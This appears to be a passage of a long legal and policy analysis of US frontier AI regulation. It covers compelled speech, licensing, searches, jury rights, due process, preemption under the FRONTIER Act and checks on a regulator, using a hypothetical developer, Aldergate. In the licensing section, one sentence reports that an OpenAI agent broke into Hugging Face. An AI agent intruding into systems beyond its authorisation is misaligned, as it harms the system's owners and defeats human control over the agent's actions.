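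xAI also argued that the law was too vague to follow. Bernal answered that twelve listed topics made the phrase "high-level summary" clear enough, and that xAI had easily used "dataset", a word it called unclear, throughout its complaint. The case went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where California called the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

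SB 53 requires more judgement from companies than AB 2013 does. Aldergate can describe how it guards its weights by stating facts, but an assessment of whether its model could help cause fifty deaths is closer to an opinion. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online services to write reports on the risks their products posed to children, because it made businesses "opine" on harmful content. The businesses had to show those reports only to the state, on request, so keeping an assessment confidential doesn't remove the constitutional problem.

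California could reasonably reply that a developer chooses its own methods and reaches its own conclusion under SB 53, and that a test for pathogen design has little to do with editorial judgement. But the state wrote the definition of catastrophic risk, and experts disagree about that risk at least as much as they do about glyphosate. The required risk assessments are probably the part of SB 53 and the RAISE Act most vulnerable to legal challenge, while short factual incident reports look much safer.

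### Whether a model is speech

An order to stop a model raises a different First Amendment question, and the answer depends on which parts of the model count as speech. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. In their view, it probably doesn't protect weights, which are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine, because nobody uses them to explain an idea to another person. They think it probably protects the model's output as the speech of the person using the model.

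The main precedent on whether source code is speech is *Bernstein v. Department of State*, in which a mathematician wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas. The court then withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never produced a new ruling, so the opinion is not binding. Judges have also not agreed on whether AI outputs are speech. In May 2025, in a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that a Character.AI chatbot's words were speech.

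Critics of regulation argue that a language model's function is expression, and that nobody can separate the weights from the text they produce. A 1983 Supreme Court decision supports this argument. The Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink, even though neither is speech. A law that withheld weights because of what people might write with them would face a similar objection. A law meant to stop models from helping with pathogens is easier to defend, because its purpose is the same whether or not the model ever discusses politics.

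### Whether licensing would survive review

Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, a district judge made a rare exception and barred *The Progressive* magazine from publishing what it presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another paper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on the order.

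Mark and Scher argue that licensing can survive a constitutional challenge because courts review it less strictly than an outright ban on publication. They draw on cases such as *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that approved films. A licensing system for speech needs clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and the official must justify a refusal. If the safety tests target dangerous conduct rather than particular ideas, only intermediate scrutiny applies. Courts have upheld limits on software based on what it does, and one let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting nuclear simulation software despite his claim that code is speech.

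An AI safety law might survive even strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid a group to teach peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations. The government didn't have to show that an attack was near. Mark and Scher think the risk of AI-assisted bioweapons fits this precedent better than loss of control over AI does, because judges may find loss of control too abstract. They wrote in 2025, before OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, and a judge would probably find loss of control less abstract now.

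Opponents' best answer starts with the official's discretion to decide whether millions of people could use a general-purpose tool for writing. In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court warned that unlimited discretion over permits for expression invites censorship, and a standard like "benefits outweigh catastrophic risk" sets almost no limit. The tests a model must pass would also mostly examine text, and Mark and Scher concede that training a model to pass them can shift its political slant.

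The argument for licensing also involves two incompatible burdens of proof. *Freedman* requires the official to justify a refusal, while the approval systems that Mark and Scher use as models, including the FDA's, require the company to prove that its product is safe. A court would probably uphold a law that set a fixed testing period and allowed an extension only on proof of a specific danger. But such a law would give up much of what supporters want from licensing, because uncertainty about a model would no longer be enough to keep it off the market.

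A narrow licensing system that covers only weapons and hacking has a good chance of surviving in court. A general duty to prove a model "safe" would be at serious risk of being struck down if judges treated models as speech. If they didn't, the agency would mainly have to stay within its statute and give sensible reasons for its decisions. Mark and Scher sensibly advise lawmakers to draft laws on the assumption that the First Amendment strongly protects models. They expect the slowness of ordinary rulemaking to be a bigger obstacle to licensing than the First Amendment.

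An emergency order under section 8 would raise the same question if it stopped Aldergate from publishing its weights. The Secretary would bear the burden of proof, as *Freedman* requires. But *Freedman* allows only a brief restraint before a judge rules, and a provisional order could last 45 days without ordinary review.

### Searches and company records

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because owners had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing a penalty for refusing.

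Aldergate could raise the same objection to an IVO's demand for its records under the FRONTIER Act. The Fourth Amendment may apply even though the IVO is a private firm. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), a case about drug tests on railway workers, the Court applied the Amendment to private searches that federal rules strongly encouraged.

The government could argue that frontier AI is a "closely regulated" industry, where inspectors need less permission. In *Patel*, the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor, guns, mining and car junkyards. Frontier AI has almost no history of federal inspection, so the argument looks weak today, though it would become stronger after some years of regulation under a statute. Congress could easily avoid the dispute by letting developers take objections to a judge before any fine begins to run. The legal standard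 for demanding documents is low. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a demand only has to be within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant, so this constitutional limit would delay inspections more often than prevent them.

### Fines without a jury

Until 2024, many federal agencies could fine a company after a hearing before one of their own judges. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined a hedge-fund manager $300,000 for fraud this way, but in *SEC v. Jarkesy* the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury. The Court reasoned that a fine meant to punish resembles the penalties that courts of law imposed when the states ratified the Seventh Amendment.

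Representative Lieu's kill-switch bill is the most vulnerable to this ruling, because it would let Homeland Security fine a company without going to court. The government would cite *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which allowed an agency to impose fines for breaking workplace-safety rules that had no counterpart in older law. Disobeying an AI shutdown order also has no close counterpart there, but the Court read *Atlas Roofing* narrowly in *Jarkesy*, and a penalty of up to $20 million a day is plainly punitive.

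The FRONTIER Act avoids most of the Seventh Amendment problem for emergency orders. The Attorney General would sue in the federal district court in Washington, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, and a jury could hear the case. The jury's role would still be modest. It could decide whether Aldergate had kept its model running, but the bill bars it from considering whether the order was justified, and under *Tull v. United States* (1987) a judge can set the size of the fine. State penalties are unaffected because the Seventh Amendment doesn't apply in state courts.

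### An order before a hearing

Due process normally requires notice and some kind of hearing before the government takes away something valuable. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court weighs the private loss, the risk of a mistake and the government's need to act quickly.

Courts have long allowed the government to act before a hearing in real emergencies. In 1908, the Supreme Court let Chicago seize rotten poultry from a cold store before any hearing. The law upheld in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is closer to the FRONTIER Act. It let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately but required officials to answer a request for temporary relief within five days. The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce much longer, 30 days, to hold a hearing and rule, but in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a decision on a suspended bank official.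 A court would therefore probably uphold section 8's timetable in general but might still find it unfair in a particular case, especially if the danger had been easy to check.

A developer has less due-process protection before it releases a model, because due process protects only what the developer already has a right to. Mark and Scher recommend that a licensing law state when a developer becomes entitled to proceed. A developer can demand a fair procedure if officials "must" approve a model that passes its tests, but could have no due-process claim if they "may" approve it, because it then has no right to approval.

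In Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, Judge Lin found that the department had retaliated against the company and denied it due process before applying the supply-chain label (*Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order*, 2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### Lawsuits against state AI laws

Nobody appears to have sued to overturn SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, but the federal government has prepared to bring such suits. In the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo of 9 January, the attorney general set up a group to challenge state AI laws under an executive order that President Trump had signed the month before. Neither the order nor the group can cancel a state law. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department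 has to refer the law, the Justice Department has to sue and a judge has to agree.

The government's first target was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which covers matters such as biased hiring software and isn't a frontier AI law. xAI sued on 9 April. It claimed the law compelled speech, burdened interstate trade, was too vague and denied equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The Justice Department asked to join the case on equal protection grounds. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintended racial and other disparities but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first such attempt since the executive order.

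*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had repealed the law by July. In June, AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state AI law. That is accurate only if joining another party's lawsuit doesn't count as going to court.

The equal protection argument would do little against SB 53, which doesn't mention race or sex. The argument that the law interferes with trade between states is also weak. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. By the same reasoning, California can probably require a safety report from a developer in Texas. Compelled speech is therefore the best remaining argument, and the Ninth Circuit's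 decision on AB 2013 will affect its chances.

Federal legislation is a bigger threat to the state laws than these lawsuits. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the FRONTIER Act, calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws with a federal one that might not survive review. Courts usually strike down only the unlawful part of a statute. A judge could therefore block the federal inspection rules and leave the ban on state rules in place, so nobody could require audits. Congress could prevent this by displacing each state duty only while the matching federal duty is in force.

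### When the government invokes national security

Judges relax some of these limits much more than others when officials cite national security. They defer most readily to predictions of danger. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and deferred to the government's concerns about what China might do with users' data.

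Judges are also reluctant to suspend a security measure while a case continues. In April 2026, the appeals court in Washington refused to pause one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, the court contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judicial interference in military procurement during a war. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's side argued at the May hearing that the Pentagon could have just stopped buying Claude. The company lost in September.

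Courts defer less on whether Congress granted a power at all. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not let the president impose tariffs, even though he had declared national emergencies. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. A developer challenging another order like the one of June 2026 would do best to argue that export-control law doesn't cover ordinary use of a model, and to say little about whether the model is dangerous.

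Retaliation claims can also succeed, but they need unusually good evidence, of a kind that more careful officials would not leave behind. Judge Lin could point out that right after the measures she was reviewing, department officials were still pursuing a contract and told Anthropic "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

*Slaughter* and *Jarkesy* will probably be the most reliable limits, because they govern how Congress designs an agency and don't depend on a judge's view of a particular threat. *Jarkesy* helps a company worried about political misuse by giving it a jury trial before some fines, but *Slaughter* adds to the risk by putting the officials who would bring the case more firmly under the president's control. The nondelegation doctrine will rarely matter, and compelled-speech doctrine threatens state transparency laws more than it threatens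 an emergency order.

The time a lawsuit takes weakens every limit that depends on one. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's measures in California on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which took effect on 2 April, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Those 24 days were fast for a federal court, but the June controls on the company's models lasted only 18 days, so an injunction on the same schedule would have taken effect after they ended.

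## Checks on the regulator and what each can prevent

A temporary ban on a model can end before a court acts on it, so legislators have good reason to add checks that don't depend on a lawsuit. Some of these checks set an end date for a power or restrict what officials can do with information. Others let Congress, auditors, employees or state governments watch the regulator and sometimes act in its place.

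Three invented cases help compare these checks. In the punishment case, an administration targets Aldergate because the company refused a government contract. In the neglect case, the Under Secretary writes no rules, licenses no IVOs and reads no incident reports. In the capture case, the Under Secretary hopes to work for Aldergate and is lenient with all the largest developers.

### Sunset clauses

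A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. According to DLA Piper, the June draft of the Great American AI Act gave its ban on state laws the same three-year limit as its transparency and audit duties, so states could have regulated again if Congress had let the ban and the duties expire. In July the sponsors narrowed the ban but dropped its end date, so the FRONTIER Act would block the state laws it covers even if the federal regulator never did its job.

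Legislators can learn little about a regulator in three years. If the draft had become law on 1 July 2027, developers would have needed an audit within a year and then every six months, so Congress would have seen about four rounds before the law expired. But three years is a very long time for a company facing punishment, because Aldergate's model would be obsolete well before the power used against it expired.

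An expiry date can also remove a protection. If the whole FRONTIER Act expired, its exclusivity clause would expire with it, and officials could again improvise with export controls. If only the emergency power expired and the exclusivity clause remained, no federal official could stop a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Expiry dates therefore suit reporting and audit duties better than they suit section 8.

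Congress's experience with the Patriot Act suggests that an end date helps mainly when legislators learn something about a power before it expires. The 2001 law set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The NSA used one of the other two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress extended that power more than once, then ended the bulk collection in June 2015, when the power came up for renewal again. By then legislators and the public knew about the programme from documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had leaked two years earlier.

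A company that dislikes a law also has an advantage when the law comes up for renewal, because it only has to block a vote. One senator's objection was enough to let the chemical-plant programme lapse.

### Limits on information and political demands

A purpose limit lets officials use information only for the reason they collected it. Data minimisation means they collect no more than they need. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, is weak on both. It restricts who in the Commerce Department can read an incident report, but not what they can use it for. Aldergate and its IVO would have to keep unredacted assessments for at least five years, and no clause requires the government to delete its own copies.

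A privately held large developer would also have to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, or did in the past five years. This information has security uses, such as finding a hidden foreign owner, but it would also give an administration that wanted to punish a developer a list of investors to pressure. Congress could restrict the list's use to checking for foreign control.

A general limit might let officials use safety reports only to enforce the Act, warn people in danger and prosecute serious crimes. That would make it harder for the government to punish Aldergate through other offices, because a procurement or tax office couldn't search the reports for something to use against the company. The same limit could do harm if the regulator neglected its duty. If a report showed that Aldergate had deceived its customers and the Under Secretary ignored it, a strict limit would keep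 the report from the Federal Trade Commission.

Legislators can suspend purpose limits when they are frightened. The Commerce Department's Census Bureau had to keep its records confidential until Congress lifted the rule in 1942. The next year, the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

Congress could also bar officials from using safety powers to dictate a model's political content. The Center for American Progress finds it easy to imagine the administration secretly demanding content changes as a condition of a model's release. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the June draft would only have required a study of how the government pressures AI companies over content. The Secretary of Commerce, one of the officials best placed to apply such pressure, would have carried out the study. The July bill contains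 neither the study nor a ban.

The First Amendment already forbids this kind of coercion, but a company may struggle to get a remedy. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a regulator can't coerce companies into cutting ties with a group because of its views. The regulator had run New York's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the RAISE Act. An appeals court later ruled that she was immune from damages.

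State officials can also make political demands without a safety law. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta as a matter of possible consumer deception, complaining that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The FRONTIER Act would leave state consumer-protection laws in place, so a ban that covered only federal officials would not cover a case like this.

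A ban on officials dictating a model's answers would need careful wording because safety rules also affect those answers, as a filter against pathogen recipes does. Congress could forbid demands based on political viewpoint and require officials to keep a public log of every request to change a model's answers. The log would probably prevent more political pressure than the ban, since officials who want to pressure a company seldom put a political reason in writing.

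### Congress and its auditors

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give Congress twice-yearly reports and copies of emergency orders, which would help guard against punishment by formal order. These documents wouldn't reveal an informal request like the one OpenAI accepted in June. Neglect would barely show up either, because the Under Secretary's yearly report, due from January 2028, must give totals for the incidents the office has reviewed but doesn't have to mention rules the office never wrote.

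Legislators can ask for more information, but an administration can often ignore them. Several senators wrote to ask about the administration's review framework for new models, according to the Center for American Progress, and the administration still had not published the framework in mid-October.

The Center also suggests letting Congress override a restriction on a model, whichever law officials had used to impose it. This would be a weak check. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by its own vote and has to pass a law, which the president can veto. In 2019, both chambers voted twice to end the national emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities to overrule him. A president who wanted to punish Aldergate would presumably veto Congress's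 override too.

Congress could instead make long orders lapse unless both chambers voted to continue them. The president couldn't keep one in force with a veto, because the order would end without Congress passing anything. But if Congress deadlocked, the order would lapse even if the model it covered was dangerous.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is better protected from the president than any executive agency. It works for Congress, and its head serves a 15-year term that the president can't cut short. The FRONTIER Act would require the GAO's yearly report on IVOs to include the number that hold a licence, which would reveal if the Under Secretary had licensed none. The bill doesn't require the GAO to examine how the Under Secretary treats individual developers or how the Secretary uses emergency orders, but it could easily be amended to add both subjects.

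The GAO has usually reported that agencies carry out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations within four years. That is a fairly good record, though many of the recommendations are modest and four years is a long time in AI. The office also depends on access to documents. In 2002 it sued for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and a federal judge dismissed the case.

### Whistleblowers inside the agency

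An agency's own staff may know that an order rests on a pretext, or that a manager suppressed a bad assessment, long before an auditor does. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal employees who disclose lawbreaking, abuse of authority or a specific danger to public safety. It would cover scientists at the Commerce Department but not those at the NSA, which runs the classified test of models' hacking ability. NSA staff have separate and generally weaker protections.

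Private staff would do much of the checking under the FRONTIER Act, and the federal-employee law wouldn't cover them. An IVO engineer whose boss softened a report to please Aldergate could be fired for telling the Under Secretary. *Congress moves at tech pace* praises the June draft's protection for AI companies' employees because it has no expiry date. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, sees a serious defect in that protection because it covers only reports of lawbreaking, and a company could create a grave danger without breaking any law.

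Insiders can expose capture, as two FAA inspectors did in 2008 when they told a House committee that a supervisor had let Southwest Airlines keep flying aircraft that were overdue for crack inspections. The FAA sought to fine the airline $10.2 million. The inspectors got a dangerous practice stopped, but the agency's relations with the companies it oversaw did not permanently improve, as the 737 MAX case showed a decade later.

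Employees will speak up only if they believe they will be protected from retaliation. Federal workers who suffer retaliation can appeal to the three-member Merit Systems Protection Board, but from January 2017 to March 2022 the board had too few members to decide appeals. The president nominates the members and, after *Slaughter*, can probably dismiss them. This check therefore depends partly on the president, whom it may need to restrain.

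### One national rule or many enforcers

Of these checks, only state governments can act in the regulator's place, and they can do so only where federal law does not preempt state law.

Supporters of a single national rule argue that frontier models are built in one state and used in all of them. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, wants any federal framework to displace state laws, arguing that a patchwork has proved costly and confusing for other digital technologies. The White House's March 2026 framework called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework would still have let states enforce general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection.

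The patchwork argument is stronger for some duties than for others. Sending one incident report to three offices puts almost no burden on Aldergate. If California required one method of testing for pathogen risks and New York required another, the burden would be much greater, and the company might have to delay a release in every state to satisfy the slowest state.

Bullock argues for federal rules for a different reason, that states lack the capacity to regulate AI safety well. Illinois's audit law tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules that might keep them from being lenient with the developers who pay them. California has a similar weakness. Bullock points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a minimal framework that describes its safety practices in general terms, and the state has no realistic way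 to demand a better one.

The argument for many enforcers is that the federal government may not use the capacity it has. Federal policy also changes with elections. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) gives the example of the process for designating financial firms whose failure could endanger the whole system, which federal officials tightened in 2023 and proposed partly reversing in 2026. State laws have also been easier to pass. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, complained to Roll Call that the June draft would turn the present floor for state AI laws into a ceiling. The Senate seemed to share this concern in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

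*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) defends dispersed authority on more theoretical grounds, drawing on the constitutional principles of federalism and separated powers. There is some empirical evidence from mortgage lending. In 2004, the federal regulator of national banks, which gets most of its money from fees on those banks, exempted them from state laws against predatory loans. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) found that national banks then made more loans with risky features in the states that had such laws. Where national banks had a large share of the market, lenders that were not exempt did the same.

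The study shows what can happen when a federal regulator removes state rules without replacing them with anything comparable. However, mortgages are very different from frontier models, and states had far more experience with lending than they have with AI.

### State powers under the FRONTIER Act

The July bill displaces much less state law than the June draft. Bullock thought the draft would probably have overridden a Texas law against developing AI to make child sexual abuse material, among other measures. He said replacing state duties on catastrophic risk with equivalent federal ones would be a very reasonable compromise, and the July bill comes close to that in scope.

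The bigger problem is that the preemption clause would apply as soon as the bill became law, before the federal duties began. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 December to set up a channel for incident reports, and developers wouldn't need a framework until July 2028. The IVO duty would start only after the Under Secretary had licensed an IVO, so an official who never licensed one could postpone it forever. If the Under Secretary neglected these tasks, companies would face fewer duties than they do now.

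California might argue that SB 53 survives because the clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" and SB 53 is already in force. Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53 as a target of the clause, which makes that reading harder to defend. The clause's ban on state incident reporting rules covers any AI model, while the federal reporting duty covers only frontier models. A state therefore couldn't require a report about a break-in by a smaller model, and the federal government wouldn't get one either.

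The clause doesn't mention orders to stop a model, and section 8's exclusivity rule binds only federal officials, so California could perhaps still adopt the emergency shutdown power that its administration recommended in November. Aldergate would argue that a state order conflicted with the federal procedure, and it might well win. Congress can hardly intend to leave states their harshest power while taking away their mildest ones, so it should still settle whether they can issue such orders.

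State attorneys general would be able to enforce the federal law in place of their states' own laws. The federal government could weaken this power in two ways.

States opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. If the Under Secretary never writes them, a developer could argue that no state has validly opted in. When the US Attorney General sues a developer, no state can start a case over the same violations, and any existing state case must pause. If Aldergate hid an incident for 90 days and faced up to $90 million in fines, a friendly Attorney General could sue first and settle for $1 million, and the states might then have no case to bring.

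Other federal laws that states can enforce, including the children's online privacy law, have similar rules, which keep a company from having to defend the same case in several courts. But this bill would also take away the state laws that an attorney general could otherwise use. Congress could let the states object to a settlement, and it could make the opt-in automatic once an attorney general sends a letter.

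Trahan's November revision would go further by keeping stronger state laws. That would protect best against neglect and capture, though this depends on how the final text defines "stronger". SB 53, for example, has a slower reporting deadline than the July bill but protects whistleblowers better. Comparing the laws duty by duty would be fairer than judging each state law as a whole, but it would leave companies with more of the patchwork that Londono objects to.

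### The checks compared

| Check | Punishment of one company | Neglect | Capture by the largest developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunset on the whole law | Too slow, and ends the exclusivity rule | Forces a vote, but a lapse ends the federal duties | Developers only have to block renewal |
| Sunset on preemption alone | No effect | Lets states act again after three years | Same, unless developers win an extension |
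| Purpose limits | Keep safety records out of unrelated cases | Can make it worse by keeping other agencies in the dark | Little help; secrecy may hide favours |
| Ban on political demands | Helps against open demands, less against hints | No effect | No effect |
| Reports to Congress | Expose formal orders but miss informal requests | Help if they must list missed deadlines | Help only if someone looks for favours |
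| Override by Congress | Weak, because of the veto | No effect | Little effect |
| GAO review | Too slow for a short order | Good at exposing it | Good at exposing it, but can't correct it |
| Protection for agency whistleblowers | Can reveal a pretext | Some help | Strong, if staff trust the protection |
| Stronger state laws stay in force | No protection | Strong | Strong |
| State enforcement of the federal law | No protection, and adds possible attackers | Weak while the opt-in depends on federal rules | Partial; a federal suit can block it |

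Many checks on punishment make it harder for the regulator to act, so it will more often do nothing. Suppose Congress had to approve any order that lasted longer than 135 days, and it deadlocked. If the order was a pretext, users would get back a model worth about $5 billion to them over the next 90 days. But if there was still a one-in-ten chance that the danger was real, the earlier figures for the pathogen case imply that the deadlock would add about $30 billion in expected harm, the same as if the Secretary had ignored the warning.

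Checks on neglect, by contrast, create more opportunities for abuse, since any state attorney general who can sue a developer might do so for political reasons, as the Missouri demands suggest. The danger is smaller than with a federal stop order, because an attorney general has to persuade a court before a company pays anything. Still, fighting several such cases could cost a small developer a lot.

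A fallback rule avoids most of this trade-off. In 1984, Congress doubted that the Environmental Protection Agency was willing to regulate hazardous waste, so it passed a law that would ban untreated waste from landfills if the agency missed its deadlines for setting treatment standards. This gave industry a reason to want the standards on time, and the agency finished the last large set by the final deadline in May 1990. Congress could similarly keep each state's duties in force until the matching federal duty has begun. An idle Under Secretary would then leave developers under state law, and a hostile one would gain no new power over Aldergate. A captured Under Secretary could still meet the deadline with a weak rule, so Congress would also need to let stronger state duties continue after the federal ones start.
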